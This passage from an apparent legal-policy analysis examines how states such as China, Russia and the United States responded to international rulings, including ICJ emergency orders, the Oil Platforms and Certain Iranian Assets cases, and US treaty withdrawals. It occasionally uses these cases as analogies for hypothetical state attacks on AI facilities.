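Owen and Guajardo, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, conclude that might makes right. They think China's defiance also frightens smaller states into silence, and ASEAN's record supports this. Bautista and Arugay, in *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail*, accept that China "plainly did not" comply, but argue that the award helped make UNCLOS the framework governments use to argue about the sea. Do Thanh Hai, a Vietnamese scholar, goes further in the National Maritime Foundation's *The South China Sea Award China Could Have Absorbed*. He believes defiance has hurt China more than partial compliance would have, because China must now enforce its claims with constant patrols, and each clash gives the Philippines another reason to work with the United States and Japan.

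Do concedes that the award did not cause this shift alone, and that Philippine politics, pressure at sea and rivalry between China and the United States all contributed. A few governments called the award binding from the start, but over the next six years only Britain and Germany moved from speaking well of it to calling it binding. Most of the visible support came close together after November 2022, by which time Russia had invaded Ukraine, Marcos was in office and the United States was expanding its military access to Philippine bases. This timing makes the causes hard to separate. Governments that had already decided to back Manila may have cited the award simply because it was convenient.

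The best evidence that the award had an effect of its own would therefore come from governments that had no alliance to serve and acted while Manila was not campaigning. The 2020 notes from Vietnam and Indonesia come close, even allowing for what Indonesia had said in 2010. The end of the oil talks in 2022 is also useful evidence, because Duterte had been trying to please China. Cabinet papers showing that the award decided the matter would be stronger still. Another test would compare the Philippines with Japan, which has American backing against China over the Senkaku Islands but no ruling in its favour. If outside governments speak up for Japan just as readily, the award adds little.

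There is much less evidence that the award has restrained China itself. China has not built on Scarborough Shoal, but the award may not be the reason, since President Obama reportedly warned Xi against building there in March 2016, four months before the award. China also does not seem to treat the Philippines any more gently than it treats Vietnam and Malaysia, which have no award of their own.

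Manila could keep using the award for years partly because the question it answers, whose waters these are, comes up whenever two ships meet. A judgment that one strike on a data centre was illegal would concern a single past event, so the victim would have fewer occasions to use it. Such a judgment would be more useful if the judges also decided when, if ever, a state may attack another's AI facility to prevent a future danger, because other governments could then apply that rule to the next threat.

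## Ignoring an emergency order: Ukraine v. Russia

The final rulings that the United States and China rejected came years after the cases began. But in March 2022, less than three weeks after Ukraine sued, the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion. Russia kept fighting despite the order. Later that year, though, it began to defend itself in court, and it has since brought its own claims against Ukraine.

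### When the Court can give an emergency order

The Court's power to order provisional measures comes from Article 41 of its Statute. The ICJ's *Allegations of Genocide* (2022), the order in Ukraine's case, lists the conditions:

- **Prima facie jurisdiction.** The treaty or declaration that the applicant relies on must appear, at first sight, to give the Court jurisdiction.
- **Plausible rights.** The applicant's claimed rights must be at least plausible, and the measures must have a link to them.
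- **Irreparable harm.** Without an order, those rights could suffer damage that no later judgment would repair.
- **Urgency.** There must be a real and imminent risk of that harm before the final decision.

At this stage the judges do not decide whether anyone has broken the law, and they make no definitive findings of fact.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether states had to obey such orders, because Article 41 speaks only of measures that the Court may "indicate". In 1999, Arizona executed Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, on the same day that the Court ordered the United States to do all it could to keep him alive. The Court settled the question in *LaGrand* in 2001, holding that its order had been binding and that the United States had broken it.

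### Suing over a false accusation

Ukraine could not sue Russia for aggression as such, because Russia had made no optional-clause declaration. But both countries belong to the 1948 Genocide Convention, and Article IX lets either party take a dispute about the convention's "interpretation, application or fulfilment" to the Court. The Soviet Union had excluded Article IX when it joined, but it withdrew that reservation in March 1989, and Russia inherited its acceptance of the article.

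Since 2014, Russia's Investigative Committee had opened criminal cases accusing senior Ukrainian officials of genocide against Russian speakers in Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces. When President Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he said its purpose was to protect people from "abuse and genocide by the Kiev regime". Ukraine's Foreign Ministry denied the accusation on 26 February and called it an excuse for aggression. Ukraine filed its case a few hours later, arguing that the two governments disagreed about whether Ukraine had committed genocide and whether the convention allowed Russia to use force to stop it.

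Ukraine complained that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide, as Drummond explains in *Introductory Note to Allegations of Genocide*. Every earlier applicant under the Genocide Convention had accused the other side of committing genocide.

### The order of 16 March 2022

Russia did not attend the hearing on 7 March. Shortly after it closed, the Court received a Russian document arguing that the judges had no jurisdiction. Russia argued that its operation was based on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, that the Genocide Convention does not regulate the use of force, and that Putin's speech had not mentioned the convention.

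The court took the document into account, as it had with irregular submissions in the Nicaragua case. It replied that the same events can give rise to disputes under more than one treaty, and that Russian officials had spoken about genocide clearly enough. It had no evidence to support the accusation of genocide, and it doubted that the convention lets a state use force on another's territory to prevent genocide. Ukraine therefore had a plausible right not to face military operations for that purpose. The harm was irreparable because people were dying.

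The ICJ ordered Russia to immediately suspend the military operations it had begun on 24 February. It also ordered Russia to ensure that any armed units it controlled, directed or supported, and any people it controlled or directed, did nothing to further those operations. Both measures passed by thirteen votes to two, with Judges Gevorgian of Russia and Xue of China voting against. The judges unanimously ordered Russia and Ukraine not to aggravate the dispute.

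Ukraine had asked for a slightly narrower order, one that would halt operations whose stated purpose was to prevent or punish genocide. Leiden Law Blog's *International Court of Justice Orders Russia to Immediately Suspend Military Operations* (2022) pointed out that the Court left out this qualification. Had the Court kept it, Russia could have announced a different purpose and carried on. But the judges refused Ukraine's request to make Russia report regularly on its compliance.

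Russia did not comply with the order. The day after it was issued, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia could not take it into account. Russian troops left the area around Kyiv at the end of March, but only after Ukrainian resistance had stopped their advance, and Russia redirected its offensive to Donbas. In September it declared four Ukrainian regions annexed.

### Why the war fell outside the treaty

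Russia raised six preliminary objections in October 2022 and appeared at the hearings on them in September 2023. By then 33 states had asked to intervene, most of them to support Ukraine's reading of the convention. The Court admitted 32 at that stage and rejected the request of the United States, which has its own reservation to Article IX.

The ICJ's judgment of 2 February 2024, *Allegations of Genocide* (2024), let only part of Ukraine's case proceed. The judges kept Ukraine's request for a declaration that there is no credible evidence that it committed genocide in Donbas. Russia had objected that a state cannot sue to have itself declared innocent, but the majority allowed the request in these circumstances because Russia had used the accusation to justify a war. By twelve votes to four, the judges dropped the claims that Russia violated the convention by invading Ukraine and recognizing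 two breakaway "republics" in Donbas. They also dropped Ukraine's demand for reparation, which belonged to this part of the case, as the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024) notes.

When a state sues under a treaty's compromissory clause, the Court asks whether the alleged facts, if proved, could breach an obligation in that treaty. Ukraine relied on Articles I and IV, which require states to prevent genocide and to punish those who commit it. A state breaches those articles by failing to do enough about a genocide, but Ukraine complained that Russia had falsely alleged one and used force on that pretext.

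Ukraine tried to close this gap in two ways. It first argued that states must perform treaties in good faith, and that Russia had abused this one. The majority agreed that this duty exists but held that good faith governs how a state carries out its obligations and does not create new ones. A state that invokes a treaty dishonestly has no valid excuse for its conduct, but it has not necessarily breached the treaty.

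Ukraine also cited the 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, where the Court said that a state preventing genocide "may only act within the limits permitted by international law". The judges answered that those limits come from other rules, such as the Charter's ban on force, and that the convention does not incorporate them. The Court had quoted the same sentence in 2022, when it found the right Ukraine claimed to be plausible.

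Nine of the thirteen judges who had voted for the emergency order, including Yves Daudet, whom Ukraine had appointed, now found that the Court had no jurisdiction over the claims about the invasion. The other four dissented. The nine judges' votes were consistent because the emergency order required only that the Court appear to have jurisdiction. This lower standard helps a victim that needs a quick ruling, since it may get a binding order under a treaty that later proves insufficient for its full case. Ukraine's order lasted almost two years before the Court rejected the claims behind it.

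President Donoghue, one of the dissenters, thought Ukraine had hurt its case by rewording its claims. Its original application had asked the Court to find that Russia's operation had "no basis" in the convention. She thought the Court could have ruled on that, because it was simply a question of whether Russia had applied the treaty in good faith. Her reading would have given Ukraine more than the judgment did, though not everything it wanted.

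The majority's result is uncomfortable because it lets a state start a war in the name of a treaty and escape judgment under it. But nearly every treaty requires good faith, so if abusing one brought in all the other rules of international law, a state that accepted lawsuits about genocide would also have accepted them about war, trade and much else. Governments would probably respond by refusing clauses that allow lawsuits. Nicaragua had more success with its friendship treaty because mining a harbour itself violated the treaty's promise of free navigation. By the same reasoning, a state whose data centre was attacked could not sue under an AI safety treaty merely because the attacker had cited it as a pretext.

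The Court stressed that states remain responsible for unlawful acts whether or not they have accepted its jurisdiction. It did not expressly revoke the 2022 order. But the order to suspend operations protected a right that belonged to the claims the Court had just dismissed, so it is hard to see what legal basis it still has.

### The invasion as a breach of an older order

Two days earlier, the Court had decided another case, which Ukraine brought in January 2017 over events in Donbas and in Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. But Ukraine again had to use treaties on narrower subjects, this time the conventions against terrorism financing and racial discrimination.

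Ukraine lost most of this case. It accused Russia of arming groups in Donbas, but the claim failed because the judges read "funds" in the terrorism financing convention to mean money and things given for their monetary value. That definition excluded weapons and training camps, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 January 2024* (2024).

In April 2017, the ICJ also issued an emergency order in this case. It told Russia to stop restricting the Crimean Tatars' representative institutions, including the Mejlis, and to make schooling in Ukrainian available in Crimea. It also told both countries to avoid aggravating the dispute. The table combines the votes in the ICJ's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024) with the Library of Congress's (2024) account of the finding on the invasion.

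| Russian conduct | Breach of a treaty? | Breach of the 2017 order? |
|---|---|---|
| Banning the Mejlis | No | Yes, 11–4 |
| Its handling of Ukrainian-language schooling in Crimea | Yes, 13–2 | No |
| Failing to investigate alleged terrorism financing | Yes, 13–2 | Order did not cover it |
| The 2022 invasion | Not before the Court | Yes, 10–5, for aggravating the dispute |

The Mejlis finding shows that a state can violate an emergency order even when the underlying claim fails. The judges thought Russia had banned the Mejlis for its politics and not because its members were Tatars, so the ban was not racial discrimination. But Russia still broke the law by keeping the ban after the Court told it to lift the restrictions. Judge Brant disagreed with this part of the ruling.

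The Court has held that Russia's full-scale invasion was unlawful in one respect, because it aggravated a dispute about terrorism financing and racial discrimination. The Court issued a declaration but awarded no compensation.

Each side could cite parts of the judgment in its favour. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, emphasised that this was the Court's first final judgment on Russian violations of international law. A dpa report in MIA, *Top UN court largely rejects Ukraine's terrorism case against Russia* (2024), called it a defeat for Kyiv, which is closer to the truth on the treaty claims.

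### Russia's counter-claims

In the genocide case, Russia filed its written defence in November 2024 and added eight counter-claims, accusing Ukraine of committing and inciting genocide and of failing to prevent and punish it. On 5 December 2025 the Court admitted all eight by eleven votes to four. Ukraine must respond by 7 December 2026 and Russia by 7 December 2027, according to ZN.UA's *Russia's Counterclaim at the International Court of Justice*, so a final judgment before 2028 is unlikely.

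Under the Court's Rules, a counter-claim must be directly connected with the original claim. The majority found that it was, because both sides' claims concern the same region, period, alleged conduct and convention. Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*, object that Ukraine now seeks only a declaration about itself, whereas Russia wants the Court to hold Ukraine responsible for breaking the treaty. They work for a group that litigates on behalf of Ukrainian victims, but Judge Abraham, who dissented, also thought the counter-claims looked more like a defence.

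Their complaint about the imbalance is hard to answer. The Court could now order Ukraine to pay reparation to Russia, but it cannot order Russia to pay for invading Ukraine. This follows from the two earlier rulings, but the judges could have used their discretion to refuse the counter-claims.

The Court found Russia's counter-claims "admissible as such", as quoted in Pavliuk and Protz's *International Court of Justice accepts Russia's counterclaim against Ukraine* (2025), which means only that it will hear them. But Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that the Court had sided with Russia, TASS reported. To win, Russia must prove genocide with "fully conclusive" evidence. The Court first found that a state had committed genocide only in November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar, according to Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026).

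### Litigating while disobeying

Russia did the reverse of what the United States did in the Nicaragua case. It stayed away at first, as it had from the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration over a seized Greenpeace ship, and took part after losing the first round. No rule prevents this, and the Court said in its 2022 order that Russia could still appear later. In the 2017 case, the Court also rejected Russia's argument that Ukraine should lose because it came with "unclean hands". The same principle now stops Ukraine from using Russia's disobedience to shut Russia out.

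Russia also benefited from taking part. Only one of its six objections succeeded, but that one removed every claim that could have led to a finding against Russia. Russia had already made the same basic argument in its document of March 2022, so its lawyers' presence may not have been decisive, but they could develop the argument and answer the intervening states. Russia could also appoint a judge for the case once Gevorgian's term ended in February 2024, and it chose Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia's Judge Ad Hoc*. He had also been Russia's appointed judge in the 2017 case, where he voted against every finding that Russia had broken a treaty or an order.

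The counter-claims are harder to explain as legal strategy, since a good defence would have been enough. Foysal's *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia's Counter-claims Admissibility Order* suggests that Russia wants to establish its story about genocide and keep a reason to criticise the Court if it loses. He thinks this may backfire, because a failure to prove genocide would imply that the invasion was illegal. That conclusion is too strong, since Russia's formal justification was self-defence, but such a failure would discredit the reason Putin gave to the public. In the meantime, Russia can present itself as a government with a pending case, and years of proceedings do it little harm.

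A great power can ignore a court's order to stop fighting and still argue its case there, because the judges cannot enforce the order but can rule in that country's favour.

### Votes, sanctions and damages

The order had little measurable effect on how governments voted. On 2 March 2022, two weeks before it, the General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. On 24 March, eight days after it, the Assembly again demanded an end to the fighting, by 140 to 5 with 38 abstentions. The Assembly had some influence on the court, since the judges cited the first resolution as evidence of urgency. The Assembly has invoked the older order over a longer period, urging Russia to comply with it in resolutions on human rights in Crimea from December 2017.

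Western governments had also imposed sanctions before the order, freezing much of Russia's central bank reserves by the end of February 2022. It is difficult to name a later measure that depended on the Court. The order gave these governments a neutral authority to cite against Russia's claim that Ukraine was committing genocide. Leiden Law Blog expected the order to influence the peace talks then under way, but they collapsed that spring.

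Ukraine still uses the rulings. In November 2026 its UN ambassador, Andrii Melnyk, asked the Security Council and the General Assembly to respond to Russia's failure to comply with them, according to Ukrinform's *Мельник закликав ООН зреагувати на невиконання Росією рішень Міжнародного суду*. Russia can veto any Council action.

Breaking a binding order is a wrong in itself, so a claimant could argue that Russia owes compensation for losses after 16 March 2022 simply because it broke the order. But no court has awarded compensation on that ground, and when the Court found that Russia had broken the 2017 order, it offered only a declaration. Ukraine's supporters have therefore set up a separate compensation process. In November 2022 the General Assembly recognised, by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions, that Russia must make reparation, and the register of damage followed. A Claims Commission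 for Ukraine, which the Centre for International Law listed among the developments of late 2025, is meant to decide what the claims are worth. The money would still have to come from Russia or from the Russian assets that other governments have frozen.

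## Ending treaties to close off lawsuits: Iran's cases against the United States

Russia disobeyed the ICJ's order but later took part in the case. The United States has tended to respond to unwelcome lawsuits by withdrawing the consent that would allow new ones. It ended its acceptance of the optional clause in 1985, then withdrew from a protocol on consular relations in 2005 and from two more treaties on a single day in October 2018. One of those two was a treaty of friendship with Iran, which had been the basis for lawsuits for almost forty years.

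### A commercial treaty and its jurisdiction clause

The United States and Iran signed the Treaty of Amity, Economic Relations, and Consular Rights in Tehran in August 1955, when the Shah was in power. Most of it is ordinary commercial law. It protects each country's companies and property in the other, and Article X guarantees "freedom of commerce and navigation" between the two territories. Article XX makes an exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". Under Article XXI, either country may take a dispute about the treaty to the ICJ if diplomacy has not settled it.

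The United States used that clause first. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages. The United States sued within the month, relying on the 1955 treaty and on protocols to two conventions on diplomats and consuls. Iran refused to appear and wrote to the Court that the hostages were secondary to 25 years of American interference in Iran. In May 1980 the judges ordered Iran to free them. They accepted the treaty as a basis for jurisdiction even though the two governments had by then broken off relations, reasoning that such a treaty matters most when difficulties arise. Iran ignored the judgment, and 52 Americans remained captive until January 1981, when they were freed under a settlement that Algeria brokered.

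American lawyers had thus helped to establish that the treaty survived the Iranian revolution. Every later case under it was Iran's.

| Case | Applicant | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran hostages | United States, 1979 | Seizure of the embassy and its staff | Iran lost in 1980 and ignored the judgment |
| Iran Air Flight 655 | Iran, 1989 | An American warship shot down an airliner, killing 290 people | Settled in 1996; the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability |
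| Oil Platforms | Iran, 1992 | American attacks on oil installations | Claim and counter-claim both failed in 2003 |
| Certain Iranian Assets | Iran, 2016 | Use of Iranian assets to pay victims of terrorism | Iran won in part in 2023; compensation undecided |
| Alleged Violations of the Treaty of Amity | Iran, 2018 | Renewed American sanctions | No final judgment |

### The attacks on the platforms

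*Oil Platforms* is the closest the ICJ has come to judging a great power's attack on a commercial installation that the attacker said served military ends.

During their war of 1980 to 1988, Iran and Iraq both laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and neutral ships suffered badly. On 16 October 1987 a missile struck the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later four American destroyers approached Iran's Reshadat oil complex, radioed a warning, waited for the crew to leave and destroyed one platform. They then wrecked a second, which was not in the original plan but which a Pentagon spokesman called a "target of opportunity". In April 1988 an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, hit a mine near Bahrain, and the explosion injured ten sailors. American forces responded four days later with a large operation, attacking two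 more oil complexes, Salman and Nasr, and destroying two Iranian frigates.

Iran's national oil company ran the platforms as a business. The United States alleged that Iranian forces also used them to track convoys by radar, coordinate minelaying and launch helicopters and small boats against merchant ships. Iran admitted it had some soldiers and equipment on the Reshadat platforms but said they were there to fend off Iraqi attacks.

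At the time, neither government mentioned the 1955 treaty. Iran sued under it in 1992 because it had no other way to bring the United States to court. In 1996 the judges allowed the case to proceed only under the sentence in Article X that promises free commerce. They held that a state can break such a promise with warships as well as tariffs. They refused to hear a separate claim under Article I, which declares "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between the two countries.

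### Why the security defence failed

The United States argued that the attacks were necessary to protect its essential security interests, and that the Court should apply only the words of Article XX, not the stricter rules on self-defence. In its full judgment, the ICJ disagreed. The judges thought that two states promising each other friendship could hardly have meant to permit unlawful attacks on each other. They also relied on a general rule that treaty interpretation must take account of other international law binding the parties. An armed attack could therefore qualify as a security measure only if it was lawful self-defence.

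This meant that the United States had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it, that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. It failed at each step:

- **The missile.** The judges could not make out Iranian launch sites in the American satellite pictures. A Kuwaiti officer testified to the missile's direction, but ten years after the event, and the Arabic version of his statement left the direction out. Nobody had recovered fragments of the missile. Shipping journals had blamed Iran, but the Court did not know what their reports were based on.
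- **The mine.** Divers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iranian stock. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq had been laying mines too.
- **Earlier incidents.** Even if Iran was behind all of them, the judges did not think they added up to an armed attack on the United States. One damaged ship was American-owned but flew another flag, and nothing showed that the mines were meant for American vessels in particular.
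- **Necessity.** The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. Attacking one of them as an afterthought also suggested that it had not been a necessary target.
- **Proportionality.** The first attack might have passed. The second belonged to an operation far too large for one damaged ship and no deaths.

The United States had asked for some discretion in judging what its security required, but the judges held that necessity in self-defence is an objective test that leaves no room for discretion. They also found that the limited military presence on the platforms did not turn them into military installations. A government that bombed a commercial data centre because a rival's army rented part of it would face the same difficulty, and would have to prove the army's role with evidence it was willing to disclose.

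### Why Iran lost anyway

The judges rejected the United States' defence but still ruled in its favour. The treaty protected commerce between Iran and the United States, and the judges found that the attacks had not interrupted any.

The Reshadat platforms were not producing oil when the United States attacked them in October 1987, because Iraq had bombed them earlier and repairs were unfinished. Ten days later, President Reagan banned imports of Iranian oil. Iran could not show that the platforms would have been producing again before the ban. By the time of the second attack, in April 1988, the ban had ended all direct trade in crude oil between the two countries. Iran pointed out that European refineries were buying its oil and selling petrol to Americans. The judges accepted this but saw two separate trades, one between Iran and Europe and another between Europe and the United States.

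It seems perverse for a state to escape liability for destroying an oil platform because it had already stopped buying the oil. Iran argued roughly this, saying that the United States was profiting from its own wrong. But Iran had never formally asked the Court to declare the embargo illegal, so the judges accepted the embargo as a fact without ruling on its legality. A victim in a similar position should challenge the trade ban and the attack together. This could easily matter for AI, where export controls between rivals may well come before any strike.

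According to the ICJ's press release *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court held by fourteen to two that the security exception did not justify the attacks, but that the attacks had not breached the treaty. It rejected by fifteen to one an American counter-claim over Iranian attacks on shipping, because none of the damaged ships had been trading between the two countries.

### The quarrel over the order of reasoning

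An exception excuses a breach, so if there was no breach, it is hard to see why the judges needed to discuss the exception at all, let alone first and at such length. In the Nicaragua case, the court had found breaches of a nearly identical treaty before considering the exception. The judges reversed that order here because, they said, the real dispute had always been about the use of force and both governments thought that issue important.

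Several judges who agreed with the result objected strongly to the Court's reasoning. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003), Higgins noted that Iran had never asked for a ruling on the exception. She thought it wrong to squeeze the law of self-defence through "the eye of the needle" of a commerce clause. She also thought it unfair, because Iran had arranged its case so that the judges would not examine Iran's own use of force. Although so much depended on evidence, the Court never said how strong the American evidence needed to be.

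*Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal* (2003) went further and denied that the Court had jurisdiction to make the finding. Buergenthal argued that once the judges found no breach of Article X, no dispute under the treaty remained, and they were condemning the United States under rules it had not agreed to let them apply. *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* called the finding an *obiter dictum* (a remark the decision did not need) that the Court had placed among its formal rulings. Judge Al-Khasawneh complained in his dissent that one paragraph joined two unrelated findings, so judges had to vote for both or neither.

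Judge Simma took the opposite view (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*). He wanted the Court to say more about the limits on force, in a year when the United States had invaded Iraq.

The objectors have the stronger legal argument. Simma replies that an important question had reached the Court and might not come back. That is true, but it does not establish consent. The judgment also gave governments reason to be wary, because it showed that a clause about trade might lead to a public finding that they had used force unlawfully, even in a case they won. The United States still kept the treaty for another fifteen years, so this judgment alone did not cause it to withdraw.

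### The sanctions order and the American exit

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restore the sanctions it had lifted. The deal gave the ICJ no role, so in July Iran sued under the 1955 treaty and asked the Court to suspend the sanctions while the case continued.

The Court granted a small part of that request on 3 October (ICJ, *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity*, 2018). The judges unanimously ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exporting medicines and medical devices, food and farm goods, and whatever civil aircraft need to fly safely, according to WorldECR's *ICJ grants Iran's plea for 'provisional measures' in US sanctions re-imposition case*. Sanctions on oil, banking and most other trade could go ahead.

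The same day, Secretary of State Pompeo said that Iran had "abused the ICJ" and that the United States was ending the treaty. He maintained that the Court had no jurisdiction over measures that protected essential American security interests. John Bolton, the national security adviser, called the order a defeat for Iran because the judges had rejected nearly all its requests. He was right that they had, so the order was an odd reason to leave the treaty, and the United States more likely left to prevent further suits.

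Ending the 1955 treaty mattered legally because the treaty was Iran's most useful route to the Court. PBS's *Pompeo says U.S. is terminating 1955 treaty with Iran* (2018) described the move as largely symbolic, which was true only diplomatically, since nobody believed the two countries were friends.

The exit was also lawful. Unlike in 1984, the United States gave the notice it had promised, in this case one year, and the treaty ended in October 2019. Ending a treaty on its own terms is the mildest kind of defiance because it breaks no promise. But it blocks only later lawsuits. Under the *Nottebohm* rule, Iran's two pending cases survived because Iran had filed them before the treaty ended. The United States kept taking part in both, although it had walked out of a case in 1985.

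The United States argued that the sanctions case was really about the nuclear deal, and that most of the sanctions concerned Iran's trade with third countries. In February 2021 the Court rejected these objections. The judges held that a measure can breach the 1955 treaty even if it arose from a dispute over another agreement, and they left the arguments about third countries and essential security for the merits stage. Only the judge whom the United States had appointed voted against jurisdiction. The case was still pending in May 2026, almost eight years after Iran brought it, according to *Case A-34*, an analysis by the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street.

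### What the exit saved the United States

Iran's other pending case shows more clearly what a state can gain by ending a treaty. Since 1996 American law has allowed victims of terrorism to sue Iran in American courts. Iran did not pay the judgments, so Congress let the winners collect from Iranian state companies and banks. The largest sum they sought was about $1.75 billion in bond proceeds belonging to Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank. The claimants included relatives of the 241 American servicemen killed in the 1983 Beirut barracks bombing. The US Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in April 2016, and Iran sued the United States at the ICJ that June.

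In its March 2023 judgment, summarised in the ICJ's *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the court ruled partly for each side. Iran lost its claim over the money of its central bank, Bank Markazi, because the court found that it had no jurisdiction. The treaty protects "companies", and the judges held that the bank did not count as one because it had bought the bonds as part of its work as a central bank, not as a business.

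Iran won its claims about its other companies. American courts had taken their property to pay for acts in which they did not appear to have been involved, after trials in which they could not take part. The Court found this unreasonable and held that the United States had violated several provisions of the treaty, including those on the taking of property and on freedom of commerce. It again rejected the essential-security exception, which the United States had invoked this time to defend a 2012 order freezing Iranian assets. The judges were willing to assume that the United States had some discretion, but they said that it had to show why the freeze was necessary and had done little more than assert that it was.

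The Iran Primer's *U.N. Court Rejects Iran's Case to Unfreeze Assets* (2023) reprints statements from both governments claiming victory. The State Department had the better claim in terms of the money at stake, and Iran in terms of the breaches the court found.

The US exit from the treaty limited what the judges could order. Iran asked them to order the United States to stop its violations, but they refused because a state has to stop breaking an obligation only while the obligation exists, and this one had ended in 2019. The State Department concluded that US terrorism laws could continue as before. Ebrahimi (2026), in *Between Procedure and Substance*, treats the outcome as a sign that treaty commitments have lasting force, since the Court kept its jurisdiction and awarded compensation in principle. That is correct for harm already done, but because the United States had left the treaty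 during the case, it was free to continue the conduct the Court ruled against.

This benefit is more limited in disputes over attacks. The duties in *Certain Iranian Assets* existed only in the treaty, but the ban on using force is also a rule of customary international law, which no state can end by giving notice. If two countries agreed by treaty not to sabotage each other's AI facilities, either could later end the treaty, along with its special promises and the access to a court it provided, but bombing the other's facilities would still be illegal.

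The Court gave the two governments 24 months to agree on compensation, but they did not. Fakti's *UN court sets deadlines for Iran and US to submit submissions* (2026) reported that Iran's written claim was due on 25 November 2026 and the American reply on 25 August 2027. Hearings may follow, so Iran will probably not know how much it is owed before 2028, twelve years after it sued, and it would then still have to collect the money.

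### Leaving the two Vienna protocols

The United States has also left the two protocols it relied on in the hostages case. They allow suits in the ICJ over the conventions they accompany, one on consular relations and the other on diplomatic relations. A state that leaves a protocol but remains in its convention keeps its rights and duties under the convention, but can no longer sue or be sued over them in the ICJ under the protocol.

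The consular convention requires police who arrest a foreigner to tell him he may contact his consulate. American police often failed to do so, and Paraguay, Germany and Mexico each sued over their nationals on death row. Mexico's case, *Avena*, ended in March 2004 with the ruling that Texas later refused to apply in *Medellín*. President Bush ordered state courts to comply with it in February 2005, and about a week later his administration withdrew from the protocol to prevent further suits.

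Mexico partly got around the US withdrawal from the protocol. In 2008, with executions approaching, it asked the Court to interpret the *Avena* judgment, which the Court's Statute allows a party to do without relying on the protocol. The judges ordered the United States not to execute José Medellín and four others while they considered the request. After Texas executed Medellín, they found that the United States had broken that order. But they said a request for interpretation did not let them decide whether the United States had also violated the original judgment. That would have required a new case, which Mexico could no longer bring under the protocol.

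The second withdrawal came on 3 October 2018, a few hours after Pompeo's announcement. Palestine had just used the diplomatic protocol to sue the United States for moving its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. In *Remarks On the Withdrawal from the Optional Protocol on Dispute Resolution*, Bolton (2018) announced that the United States would leave the protocol and review every other agreement that might expose the country to suits at the ICJ. Palestine's case survived because it was filed before the withdrawal, but in 2021 Palestine asked the Court to postpone the hearings to allow for negotiations.

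Because of these exits, if militants seized an American embassy today, the United States could no longer sue under either protocol or the 1955 treaty, as it sued Iran in 1979. Successive administrations have evidently judged that the country is more likely to be sued than to sue. That is probably true of the world's most active military power, and any great power that expects to carry out strikes abroad could reach the same conclusion.

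### Case A-34 and the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer. If the 1955 treaty had still been in force, Iran would almost certainly have invoked it. Iran might well have lost, because it would have struggled to show that the bombing interrupted any trade with the United States. But it could have asked for an emergency order, and *Oil Platforms* suggests that it might have obtained a ruling on self-defence even if it lost the case.

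Iran went instead to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a nine-member panel in The Hague that the two countries created in 1981 as part of the Algiers Accords, the settlement that freed the hostages. The case, A-34, became public in May 2026. Iran has not published its claim, but Iran International's *Iran files case against US at Hague arbitration court* (2026), quoting the Iranian news agency Tasnim, reported that it covers attacks on nuclear facilities, economic sanctions and threats of force. Doughty Street links the choice of forum to the American exit from the treaty, which had left Iran with few ways to bring a case before the ICJ.

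Either government may bring a dispute about the meaning or performance of the Accords for as long as the tribunal exists. Some reports suggested that Iran was decades too late, but they confused these disputes with private claims, which claimants had to file by January 1982.

Iran reportedly relies on the first paragraph of the Accords' General Declaration, in which the United States "pledges that it is and from now on will be" American policy not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs. The main issue is whether that sentence creates a legal duty. Iran raised this issue in August 1996, when it filed Case A-30, accusing the United States of breaking the same pledge through sanctions and covert operations.

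The United States would probably answer as it did in A-30. According to the passages that Doughty Street quotes, it called the pledge a "general political commitment" that confirmed existing policy and bound nobody. It cited the text's lack of specific obligations or standards, the drafting history, and both governments' later conduct. It argued in the alternative that it had kept the pledge, because its measures responded to Iranian terrorism abroad and did not touch Iran's internal affairs. It also argued that Iran's own unlawful conduct should bar the claim.

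The wording allows the American reading. A promise that it "will be the policy" not to do something is weaker than a promise not to do it, and governments that want a firm duty usually write "shall not". But "pledges" is a strong word for a description of policy, and the sentence is the first term Iran received in return for giving up 52 hostages. It would be strange if that term had no legal value. The tribunal could reasonably decide either way.

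If the pledge is binding, the next question is whether a nuclear programme is an internal affair. The United States would presumably argue that the risk of nuclear proliferation concerns every country. Doughty Street finds that argument plausible for strikes meant to stop proliferation, but much weaker for any action aimed at regime change. A government that bombed a foreign AI laboratory to prevent superintelligence would have a similar but weaker argument, because AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran has joined.

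The 2025 bombing should be easier to prove than the acts alleged in A-30, because the American government announced it. In A-30, Iran has to establish what American agents did in secret.

The delay is a much bigger obstacle. The tribunal is taking the remaining disputes between the two governments in order, and it has still not decided A-30 after thirty years. Even a request for interim measures could wait for years. Doughty Street therefore expects the filing to have more political than legal effect for now.

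## How often great powers obey rulings against them

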